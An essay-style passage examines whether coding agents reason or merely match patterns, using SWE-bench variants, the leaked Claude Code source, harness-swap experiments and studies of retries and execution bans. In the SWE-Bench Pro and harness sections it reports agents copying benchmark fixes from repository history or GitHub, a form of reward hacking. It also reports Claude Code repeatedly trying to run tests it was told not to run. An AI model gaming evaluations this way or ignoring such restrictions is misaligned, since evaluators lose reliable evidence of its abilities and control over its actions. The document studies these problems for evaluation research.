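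New issues can also end up in the training data of later models. SWE-bench-Live (2025) began with 1,319 recent tasks from 93 repositories and had grown to 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories by June 2025, with monthly updates planned. A model trained in 2026 could have seen the fixes for all of those tasks, which makes its score difficult to compare with that of an earlier model trained before the fixes were published.

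### Private code and SWE-Bench Pro

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* relies on restricted access instead of recent dates. It describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licenses, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. Scale expects these licenses to deter developers from training on the code, but the deterrent is only legal, since the code is on the open internet. The 276 private tasks are a stricter test because they come from the unpublished code of 18 startups. Scale is keeping the remaining 858 tasks for later use.

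The tasks are also larger than those in Verified. The reference solutions change 107 lines in four files on average, while those for the quickest problems in Verified change five lines. Human experts expand each task into a problem statement and a list of requirements.

In the first results, GPT-5 had the highest score on the public set, 23.3%. On the private set, it scored only 14.9%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%. Scores on both sets are now much higher. The table combines Scale's public-set scores with private-set scores that Morph, which sells AI coding services, copied from Scale's leaderboard in September 2026. All four models ran in mini-swe-agent.

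| Model | Public set | Private set | Difference as a share of the public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 9% |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 27% |

The private scores have margins of error of about six points, so the difference for Claude Opus 4.6 may be due to chance. The larger differences could mean that the models had memorized some of the public code or that the startups' code is harder. The private scores matter more than these differences, because memorized fixes can't explain how models resolved between 43% and 52% of substantial tasks in code that was never published.

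Copying might explain some of it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, found in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that agents with an unrestricted command shell could obtain the finished fix without remembering it. They could search the repository's stored history, which included later changes, or download the corrected code. Morph cites a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the history in 21% of 100 public tasks. According to Morph, Scale hasn't published whether its leaderboard runs used a version of mini-swe-agent that closes this loophole.

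CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub. GPT-5.4 then solved 54.7% of the public tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. Access to the history and GitHub therefore accounts for little of that score. This result is less reassuring for other models, because an outside audit that Morph describes caught two Claude models, but not GPT-5.4, copying from the history.

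### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after abandoning Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. By then, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one in its repository, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each suspicious task independently and identified 249 as broken.

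Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and some instructions left out requirements or pointed toward the wrong behavior. A correct solution can fail in these cases, as with the flawed problems in Verified. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete repairs. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

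The faults therefore distort scores in both directions. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, at most 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105. Weak tests may explain some of these passes. As on Verified, the rest are better evidence of memory or good guesses than of reasoning.

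OpenAI audited only the public set, so the private tasks may have a different error rate. According to Morph, Scale released a second version of the public set on September 22, with 642 validated tasks and a rule that agents must work offline. Scores on this version aren't directly comparable with earlier scores.

### Familiar repairs in unfamiliar code

These tests count less against the template version of the thesis than against the recall version. Renaming a program doesn't change its logic, and a newly reported bug may need a familiar kind of repair. Checking whether something exists before overwriting it, as in the Django problem, is a routine precaution. A model that had learned many such repairs from other projects could apply them in disguised, new or private code.

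An agent using a repair template would still have to find out which repair applies and where. In the disguised Django run, the agent had to work out that render_FOO_label was the method in the issue, find the code that generated it, and notice that the code made no check. It had to get these three findings from the repository. Even if searching, reading and reproducing also count as a template, that procedure is too general to determine any of them.

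Scale Labs found that success falls as the solution involves more lines and files. Both sides would expect this, because a 107-line change across four files is less likely to match one stock repair and also gives a reasoner more chances to make a mistake. Size is a poor substitute for novelty, since a long change may consist of many routine pieces. A test of the template version would have to compare routine repairs with unusual ones of about the same size, in code that the model has never seen.

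## Claude Code and the claim that the surrounding program does the reasoning

Even when the repository is disguised or the bug is new, the program around the model still runs the agent's commands and returns the results. According to the assisted version of the thesis, whatever reasoning the agent shows comes from that program and the tools it runs. Gary Marcus made the best-known argument of this kind in April 2026, about Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

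### The leaked code and Marcus's argument

Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update contained a debugging file that exposed the tool's full architecture. The leak covered the program that runs on a user's computer, not the Claude models it calls.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described the component print.ts as a 3,167-line kernel at the center of Claude Code. He said it was in large part one big if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. Such rules belong to symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programmers write out knowledge and logic explicitly. Marcus argued that Anthropic used them because a pure language model is too erratic to get patterns right every time. He called the result neurosymbolic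 because it combines neural networks with symbolic code. He wrote that Claude Code is better because of this combination, not because of scaling (training ever larger models on more data).

Claude Code contains a lot of conventional code. Whether that code explains how well the agent works depends partly on what the code does.

### What print.ts does

Marcus's figures match those in an article he linked to, *The Snake That Ate Itself*, which presents them as an example of bad engineering. The 3,167 lines are a single function inside print.ts. According to a programmer cited in the article, the function contains the agent's run loop and code for handling the user's interrupt signal, rate limiting, logging in to Amazon's cloud service, loading plugins, switching models and recovering from interrupted turns. The programmer thought it should have been eight to ten separate modules. The pattern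 matching that the article ridicules is in another file, which searches users' messages for swear words to detect frustration.

*Inside Claude Code*, an unsigned description whose writer claims to have read every file, explains what print.ts does. The file is named after the --print option, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, runs Claude Code without its interactive interface and prints the result. Other programs use this mode to control Claude Code automatically. In this mode, print.ts reads each incoming message, identifies its type and acts on it. Depending on its type, a message can stop the current turn, end the session or change the model. If someone starts Claude Code in a terminal without the option, the program opens the interactive interface and runs different code.

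The agent's working loop is in query.ts, a 1,729-line file. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) also places it there. The "run loop" on the programmer's list is probably an outer loop that accepts a message and starts the one in query.ts.

On each pass through the inner loop, the program shortens the conversation record if necessary and sends it to the model. If the reply calls a tool, such as a file search or an edit, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and begins another pass. Otherwise, the loop normally ends. The model therefore chooses what to read, what to change and when to stop.

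The program makes decisions too, such as when to retry after a network failure. It also asks for confirmation before destructive actions, which *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts as part of a harness's control over the agent. But when the record grows too long, Claude Code has Haiku, a smaller Anthropic language model, decide what to keep and write a summary.

None of the functions in these descriptions locates a bug or works out a repair. A long task needs the if-then code to keep the session running, but that doesn't show that the code does the reasoning.

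### Marcus's record on hybrid systems

Marcus had called for hybrids long before Claude Code existed. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that the mind manipulates symbols and variables in ways that common neural networks of the time could not. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) argued that deep learning needed other techniques alongside it to reach general intelligence. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he set out a four-part program that starts with a neurosymbolic system and continues with work on knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. He now writes that the first part has been achieved.

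Supporters of the general claim made it before the result, so they didn't invent it to explain the result away. The most useful AI agents do combine a network with conventional programs. But the prediction didn't specify how much of the work the symbolic part would do, and a function that sorts messages and loads plugins is far from the knowledge and reasoning that Marcus asked for in 2020.

His explanation of Claude Code's success is more specific, but he gave it only after the leak. It can still be a fair explanation because it makes new predictions. If the symbolic code is responsible, the same model should do clearly worse in a program that has almost none of it. If scaling isn't responsible, putting a stronger model into Claude Code should bring little improvement.

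### Why tool calling is a weak kind of hybrid

A reader objected in a comment under Marcus's post that language models have had conventional code around them almost from the start. The reader said that a check for objectionable text in GPT-3 used simple string matching. If such code makes a system neurosymbolic, SWE-agent with GPT-4 was neurosymbolic too, and the label can't explain why later agents solve so many more problems.

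Researchers don't agree on what the label covers, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, published months before the leak, calls the definition blurry. In one approach it describes, a language model uses a rule-based program partway through its work, much as a person might use a calculator. If that counts, any agent that runs Python code is a hybrid. But the computer scientist Brandon Colelough told the magazine that the field needs something to oversee a closer integration, instead of different engines taking turns. In Claude Code's loop, the model and the surrounding program clearly take turns.

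In stronger hybrids, the symbolic part contains knowledge of the problem itself. The Go program AlphaGo searched a tree of possible moves and used neural networks to choose which branches to explore. The day after his post on Claude Code, Marcus praised another example in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Researchers at Tufts University had combined a neural network with a symbolic planner for a robot version of the Towers of Hanoi. Their hybrid solved 95% of three-block problems, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. On a four-block version that neither kind of system had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems always failed.

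In the Tufts system, the planner worked out the order of the moves, so that reasoning happened outside the network. No comparable planner appears in the descriptions of Claude Code. Marcus himself noted that the Tufts system was built for one purpose and that Claude Code still makes many mistakes.

### Changing the program and changing the model

Two experiments can separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding program. One changes the model and keeps the program fixed, and the other does the reverse. If the program does most of the reasoning, changing it should affect the results much more than changing the model.

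The best scaffold to compare with Claude Code is mini-swe-agent, because it does so little. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven scaffolds, including the leaked version of Claude Code. It found that mini-swe-agent has a simple loop, one prompt template, one tool, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. The program sends the model the whole list, runs the shell command the model returns, adds the output to the list and repeats. Claude Code has 43 tools and can start further agents to handle parts of a task.

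Barbaste and colleagues concluded that the sophistication of a program's loop doesn't predict its benchmark score. In spring 2026, developers reported 74% or more on SWE-bench Verified for mini-swe-agent and 72.7% for Claude Code. Those scores came from different models at different times, so they only weakly support the conclusion. Most of the extra code in the larger programs deals with safety, convenience and ways to add features.

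In a controlled comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, on problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agents worked offline because, in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han also repeated many runs without changes, because an agent rarely solves exactly the same set of problems twice.

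The table shows how many of the 45 hardest problems each of four models solved in one run. Engineers had expected each of these problems to take more than an hour.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |

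Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 problems in every program, including the minimal one. Inside Claude Code, replacing the Qwen model with Opus 5.5 more than tripled the number of solved problems.

Liu and Han also counted how many problems changed from solved to unsolved, or the reverse, between two runs. Repeating a run changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the hard problems. Changing the program also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. But with only 45 problems, the comparison would miss a true difference of 13 percentage points about half the time.

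They used most of the remaining problems to look for smaller effects. Claude Code scored an average of 0.2 points higher than mini-swe-agent across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The intervals for single models are wider and rule out only differences of more than 5 points. Whatever print.ts contributes to Claude Code as a product, mini-swe-agent solved almost exactly as many bugs with a core of about 100 lines.

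These results and a smaller check count heavily against Marcus's explanation. In the check, Liu and Han gave Claude Opus 5 a year-old release of Claude Code, and it solved within one problem of its usual number. They also cite a study in which the same model showed no significant gain across 35 consecutive releases of another agent program. The results don't prove that scaling is responsible instead, because the models differ in training methods as well as size.

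Results on public leaderboards are consistent with the controlled experiment. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined 80 approaches, from single models without an agent loop to teams of cooperating agents. No architecture consistently performed best, but most of the best entries used proprietary models, especially Claude 4 Sonnet. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because developers with good scaffolds may also have chosen good models.

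A stronger model may do better only because it remembers more of the old fixes in SWE-bench Verified or applies learned templates more reliably, so success can depend on the model even if the model doesn't reason. The swaps therefore weaken the assisted version of the thesis but not the recall and template versions.

### Cases in which the program matters

Some combinations of model and program do work badly. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two programs on the larger set of problems, probably because the model sometimes exceeded the length limit on a single response. Claude Code prompted it to continue when this happened, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-swe-agent on the hard problems, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

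Other researchers have found bigger differences between programs, but some of these depend on how well each program was connected to the test. Liu and Han describe a study in which the scores of five programs running the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. One of those programs scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), another benchmark for agents, scores varied by 4.9 points across five programs running one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one program. Most of those figures come from single runs.

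Liu and Han also cite a finding that seems to support the template version. Models fine-tuned on the runs of one agent program scored as much as 29 points lower in another, while untuned models varied far less. A model that had learned to repair software in general should cope with a different set of tools, so the fine-tuned models had apparently learned habits specific to one program.

Context management determines which earlier actions and results a model can still see. In another study that Liu and Han cite, a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score in a context window of only 20,000 tokens. A model that loses the record of its work may also lose what it had learned about the problem, so the gain is compatible with the model making the inferences and the program preserving them. The gain would support Marcus's explanation much better if the package had worked out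 the solutions itself.

### Repairing code from one long context

Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode all give the model a loop, a record of its work and a computer that runs its commands. Swapping one for another can't show how much the model's success depends on these shared features. An experimenter has to remove the loop to test that.

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, a study from the ICLR 2026 conference, did so with problems from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first ran several models in mini-swe-agent. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved up to 31% of 100 problems. The models' successful runs usually stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and longer runs succeeded less often.

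The researchers then asked models to write the whole repair in one response. They put the files that needed changing into the prompt, so the model didn't have to search for them, and filled the context up to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5-nano now solved none of the issues. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model trained for programming, solved 7%.

The researchers concluded that agents succeed mainly by breaking a task into steps that each need only a short context, rather than by reasoning over a lot of code at once. This is good evidence that the models behind these agents can't take in a whole code base and deduce the fix. It also matches the early SWE-agent results, in which GPT-4 Turbo did far better in an agent loop than in a single attempt.

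The size of the drop is harder to interpret because removing the loop changed several things at once. The model could no longer run code, read an error or correct a mistake. It also had to write its changes in a strict patch format, and malformed patch headers were among the common failures. An agent avoids that problem because it edits the files directly and ordinary software then produces the patch. Some of the failed responses may have contained the right idea in an unusable patch.

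The link between long runs and failure doesn't prove that length caused the failures either, because harder bugs take more steps and are also more likely to go unfixed. A cleaner experiment would keep the single response and the output format fixed and vary only the amount of irrelevant code. The models were also small or fairly old by 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best models use long contexts.

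A skeptic could reply that if splitting a task up is what makes it solvable, the program that does the splitting deserves the credit. That is a fair description of the million-move Towers of Hanoi experiment, where the researchers chose the steps and wrote the strategy into every prompt. But mini-swe-agent has no list of subtasks and runs whatever command the model writes, so the model chooses to search for a function, then read it, then test an idea about it. The loop lets the model work in small steps, but the model has to choose useful ones. Although it could be following a familiar routine when it chooses them, the routine alone doesn't determine what is wrong with the code, as in the disguised Django problem.

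### The model or the whole system

The pattern-matching thesis is about language models, but agents are larger systems that include them. Someone could consistently hold that the model only matches patterns while the system as a whole reasons. The systems reply to Searle's Chinese Room is similar. Its defenders accept that the person in the room understands no Chinese, but hold that the person, the rulebook and the paper together do.

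Marcus wrote that calling code means having symbolic AI do an important part of the work, and he is right about this part of the division of labor. If an agent writes a script to find out what a function returns, the Python interpreter derives the answer by exact rules, and the model only reads it. This is equally true of mini-swe-agent and Claude Code, so none of the evidence from swapping the surrounding program refutes it.

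Anyone who gives the rest of the credit to the system has to identify which part of it made the inferences about the particular bug. The loop in mini-swe-agent is identical for every problem and contains no information about Django. The interpreter shows what code does, but only for the code and inputs that the model selects. In the disguised Django run, the agent found that the program never checked for an existing method before replacing it. A search command can display that code, but it can't identify the missing check or connect it to the user's complaint. Those conclusions had to come from the model, whether by reasoning or by matching the code to a familiar fault.

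People also reason with outside help. Programmers write notes, search through files and run a compiler to find their mistakes. The professionals whom METR timed worked in the same computing environment as the agents. Nobody concludes that the notes did the reasoning. If using such aids showed that an agent wasn't reasoning, it would show the same about most human programmers.

The comparison also limits what an agent's success can show about its model. A person who can multiply six-digit numbers on paper may be unable to do it mentally. Similarly, an agent's repair is evidence of what a model can do with a record of its earlier steps, not of whether it could produce the repair in a single response. The long-context study suggests that some models could not.

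Where to draw the boundary depends on what the thesis is meant to explain. If it concerns only what a model can work out before it writes anything down, agents provide little evidence against it. But that boundary also excludes a reasoning model's written working, which the model produces and then uses. The thesis is bolder if it also covers models that can write down and reuse their own results, and we can use agents to test that version. Under the working definition of reasoning, intermediate results must affect later steps, but they don't have to stay inside the network.

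Unlike notes, however, which contain only what someone has put in them, a test can reject a wrong repair and let the agent try again. Liu and Han's experiment offers limited evidence that agents don't always need this kind of help. When they removed Claude Code's shell, its main tool for running programs, Claude Opus 5 still came within one problem of its usual score on the 45 hard problems. The check covered only one model, which may have remembered the benchmark's fixes, so it doesn't show how much other agents depend on learning that a repair failed.

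## Whether retries and automatic tests can account for the success

A programmer who doesn't understand a bug can sometimes fix it by guessing, running the tests and guessing again. If coding agents succeed this way, the model only supplies guesses and the tests filter out the wrong ones. Even a simple agent such as mini-swe-agent lets a model do this. If agents rely on this method, they should need many guesses per repair and do much worse when they can't run code.

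### A model that proposes and critics that check

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, February 2024) describes a loop in which a language model proposes a plan and outside programs, called critics, check it. If the plan fails, the model receives the criticism and proposes another. If the critics never accept a faulty plan, every plan that leaves the loop is correct. That guarantee comes entirely from the critics, but whether the loop ever finds a plan depends on the model, because the critics can only check what it proposes.

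The group based this view on its own experiments. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 Blocks World problems but none of the 600 with disguised names. In another experiment, GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a color. It did badly and was no better at checking colorings than at producing them. Its first answers were better than those it reached by criticizing its own work and trying again, because it failed to recognize correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones.

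Kambhampati and colleagues saw no reason to expect useful criticism from a model unless its training data included corrections as well as correct answers. Their evidence is about models from 2023 and 2024, but their framework applies to any model. A coding agent with a test suite looks like an example of it, although a test suite is not a sound critic, since a faulty program can pass every test.

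### How far retries can go

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent try, and a perfect check picks out any correct answer. The chance that k tries include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 100 tries, this is 87% if p = 0.02 and 0.01% if p = 0.000001. At the lower p, an even chance of success would take about 693,000 tries. Making k tries can multiply the chance of success by at most k. Automatic tests discard wrong answers, but they can't add a right answer that the model never proposes.

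Retries alone don't explain a 2% success rate. Almost every possible change to a large program would fail to fix a given bug, so a model that finds a working repair once in 50 tries has already excluded nearly all the changes that fail. It might do this by recall, by template or by reasoning. Retries help in all three cases, so crediting them doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of retries. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which the researchers think had seen less code in training, solved none even with 10,000 tries.

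Brown and colleagues also tested an agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues whose fixes each change a single file. They ran the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 times on each issue. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one run, and 56% when a success in any of the 250 runs counted. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. A score that counts the best of many runs can therefore make a weak model look much stronger than it is.

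A user with a new bug couldn't have obtained the 56%, because the benchmark's own grading tests picked out the successful runs. Without an automatic check, more tries help far less. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 tries and to 98.4% in 10,000. Over the same range, the best method of choosing one of those answers, by voting or with a scoring model, raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

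The SWE-bench Lite result also shows that the chance of success varied widely between issues. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each run, 250 runs would have solved practically all of them, but 44% remained unsolved. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyzed the runs and found that the unsolved share shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−0.12), where k is the number of tries per issue. By that formula, ten times as many tries would solve only about 24% of the remaining issues, and solving half of them would take more than 300 times as many tries.

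Agents have since reached higher scores in single runs. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent. Adding a second model, trained to rank alternative actions at selected steps, raised its score to 77.2% and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.6% to 74.3%. Verified is a different set of issues from Lite, so these scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2024. Still, most of these agents' success came without the extra selection, so the chance of success per run, which the retry formula takes as given, had itself become high.

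### Which tests the agent can see

Pass@1, the usual score on SWE-bench Verified, counts one submitted repair per problem. Because the grading tests are hidden, the agent can't use them to guide its work or to choose among its repairs. Pass@1 therefore rules out the kind of selection that produced the 56%, but an agent can still retry before it submits. Martinez and Franch found that some leaderboard systems check and rank candidate repairs before submitting one, and any agent that can run code can test its repair and revise it.

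During a run, an agent can use the project's existing tests and any it writes itself. The existing tests can show that a change has broken something, but the unrepaired program normally passes them too, so passing them is little evidence that a repair works.

The agent has to write its own test to expose the bug, which means working out what the program should have done. Running the test then shows whether the program does that, but the result is misleading if the model got the expected behavior wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counted a model-written test as correct if it failed on the buggy code and passed after the maintainers' fix, and if the accompanying regression tests also passed. When the model was simply asked for tests, only 13% were correct. The paper's own method raised this to between 23% and 46%. The paper reports that even imperfect tests can improve repairs, but tests this unreliable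 are far from the sound critics in Kambhampati's framework.

Agents differ greatly in how often they write tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied runs on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.2 created a test file for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created test files for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. In the test files of the five models that wrote them regularly, print commands outnumbered automatic checks, so the agents often used the files to find out what the program did.

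Comparing models can't show whether the tests helped, since the models differ in other ways. The researchers therefore changed the prompt and ran four of the models again.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Solved with original prompt | Solved with new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 |
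| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though the data for Kimi K2 Thinking are compatible with a loss of up to six percentage points. The agents didn't always obey the prompt. Even without new test files, they could run existing tests or short pieces of code, so this experiment doesn't show how they perform without any feedback from running the program.

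### Agents that may not run the program

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to removing that feedback. They told agents not to run tests or project scripts and left out the other software each project needs to run. The agents could still search, read and edit files. The table shows how many of the first 100 problems in each set the agents solved.

| Agent and model | Problem set | Solved without running code | Solved with no restriction |
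|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 73 | 75 |

On average, the ban cost 1.25 percentage points. If agents succeeded mainly by guessing and checking, it should have cost most of the score.

Codex almost never broke the ban on running tests, but Claude Code kept trying to run them and obtained a usable result about 0.4 times per problem, compared with about five times when it was allowed to run them. When the researchers then blocked the test commands, Claude Code solved 63 of the Verified problems, four fewer than without restrictions. The sets were also small, at 100 problems each, so a true loss of several points could go unnoticed. Only the Codex results on Verified were precise enough to establish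 that the difference was under five points.

The agents' behavior helps explain why they lost so little. In 54% to 66% of cases, they edited the code only once, whether or not they could run it, which leaves little room for guessing again. Their checks were also poor at catching mistakes. Of the repairs that failed the official tests, 81% to 100% had passed the agents' own checks.

Under the ban on execution, a model could still produce a fix from memory rather than by reasoning. Lin and colleagues argue that the agents weren't reciting fixes, because their repairs with and without execution were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex. But a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently each time. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training data ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified, and it did about equally well with and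 without execution. This doesn't rule out memory, because the fixes in Verified are older than the benchmark and may have been in the training data. The model also solved only 6 to 14 problems in each set of 100.

The results under the ban on running code therefore count against the idea that tests explain most of the success. The results on disguised repositories and new issues count against recall, but most agents in those experiments could run code. Banning agents from running code in repositories the model has never seen would test both explanations at once.

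### Error messages and blind retries

When a first attempt fails, a model that reasons should be able to use the error message to find out what went wrong. If the model only makes proposals and the verifier filters them, repairs made using the message should succeed no more often than fresh attempts. Any extra attempt can succeed by luck, so a fair test compares repairs with the same number of new attempts.

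*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared retries with and without the failed program, using three small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 short programming tasks. After a failure, the model had up to eight more tries. In one condition it received only the task again. In the others it also received its failed program, with either a bare notice that the program was wrong or the failing input, the expected result and the actual result.

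| Model size | Task again | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

The test results made no measurable difference compared with the bare notice. Starting afresh worked better for the two smaller models and about equally well for the largest, and used the fewest tokens. Models that received their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their addition task.

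The skeptical description is accurate for these small models. The tests filtered their proposals, and the models made no measurable use of the content of the test results. The harm was smaller for models whose first attempts were better. Verma's explanation is that these models had better programs to edit, not that they used the test results better.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that repair by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't always beat fresh attempts with the same budget. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven newer models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that repair compares better with fresh attempts as models become more capable.

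The models in Arimbur's study repaired about 77% of errors in which the program used an undefined name, where the problem is nearly explicit in the error message, but only about 45% of errors in which the program ran but gave a wrong result. A model can fix many undefined-name errors with a stock response to a familiar message. To fix a wrong result, it has to work out which part of the program's logic produced it. Repairs of wrong results are therefore better evidence of reasoning, although a fresh try would also have produced some of them.

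In both studies, the model worked on short, self-contained functions and received feedback from the tests that scored it. An agent in a repository has more code to investigate and never receives feedback from the grading tests. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much agents learn from their errors when fixing real bugs.

### Training on checked answers

Removing the tests during a run doesn't remove their influence on the model's training. Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes responses like the correct ones more likely. A skeptic can argue that this training builds the program's judgments into the model, so the model makes good proposals without having learned to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in 2024, when they suggested that plans approved by sound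 critics would make better training data than unchecked ones.

In 2025, researchers began to dispute what this training adds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The paper concluded that all the trained models' reasoning paths already existed in the base models. Training made successful paths more frequent, but the models also lost some paths that the base models could find.

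Training can make a model more likely to succeed on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve with many tries. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per try of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. With one try per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only the first.

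Pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can work out, because over hundreds of tries a model may reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked for this by reading 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to school arithmetic problems, all with final answers marked correct. More than 90% followed valid steps, even on problems that the model rarely got right. Correct answers from faulty reasoning may be more common on other kinds of problems.

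A later experiment widened the range of problems that models could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated tries to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a base model could solve. A teacher then gave guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning made the new solution patterns more reliable. Models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families solved more problems, both on their first try and within 256 tries.

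The two results are compatible, because the new patterns in the second experiment came from the teacher. If the model never solves a problem, a pass-or-fail reward has no success to strengthen, just as retries achieve nothing when p is zero. Training with such rewards can still build new abilities gradually if practice on easier problems makes a first success on harder ones possible.

Neither result supports the claim that the verifier does the reasoning. If the successful paths were already in the base model, the verifier only selected them. A reward also indicates only that an answer passed, not which line of the program was wrong or why.

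The training argument is more useful to someone who holds the template version of the thesis. Practice on checked exercises could make a model apply its templates more reliably, which would raise first-try scores without giving it any new ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

### Judging code without running it

Kambhampati's claim that models can't verify their own work also applies to code. An agent that can't run a program has to predict what the program will do. According to *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), earlier benchmarks such as CRUXEval exposed weaknesses in models' predictions. To test this ability on real repositories, Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave an agent two fixes for the same bug and asked whether both would produce the same test results. The agent could read the repository and the tests but couldn't run them, although it could run small scripts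 of its own to check how Python behaves.

The researchers built a hard set of 170 pairs of repairs that various agents had submitted for SWE-bench Verified, including pairs that looked alike although only one repair worked. Guessing would be right half the time. With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 78.2% of the pairs. When the researchers required it to write down what each repair changed, follow each test through the code and give evidence for its conclusion, its accuracy rose to 88.8% and its average number of steps rose from 10 to 28.

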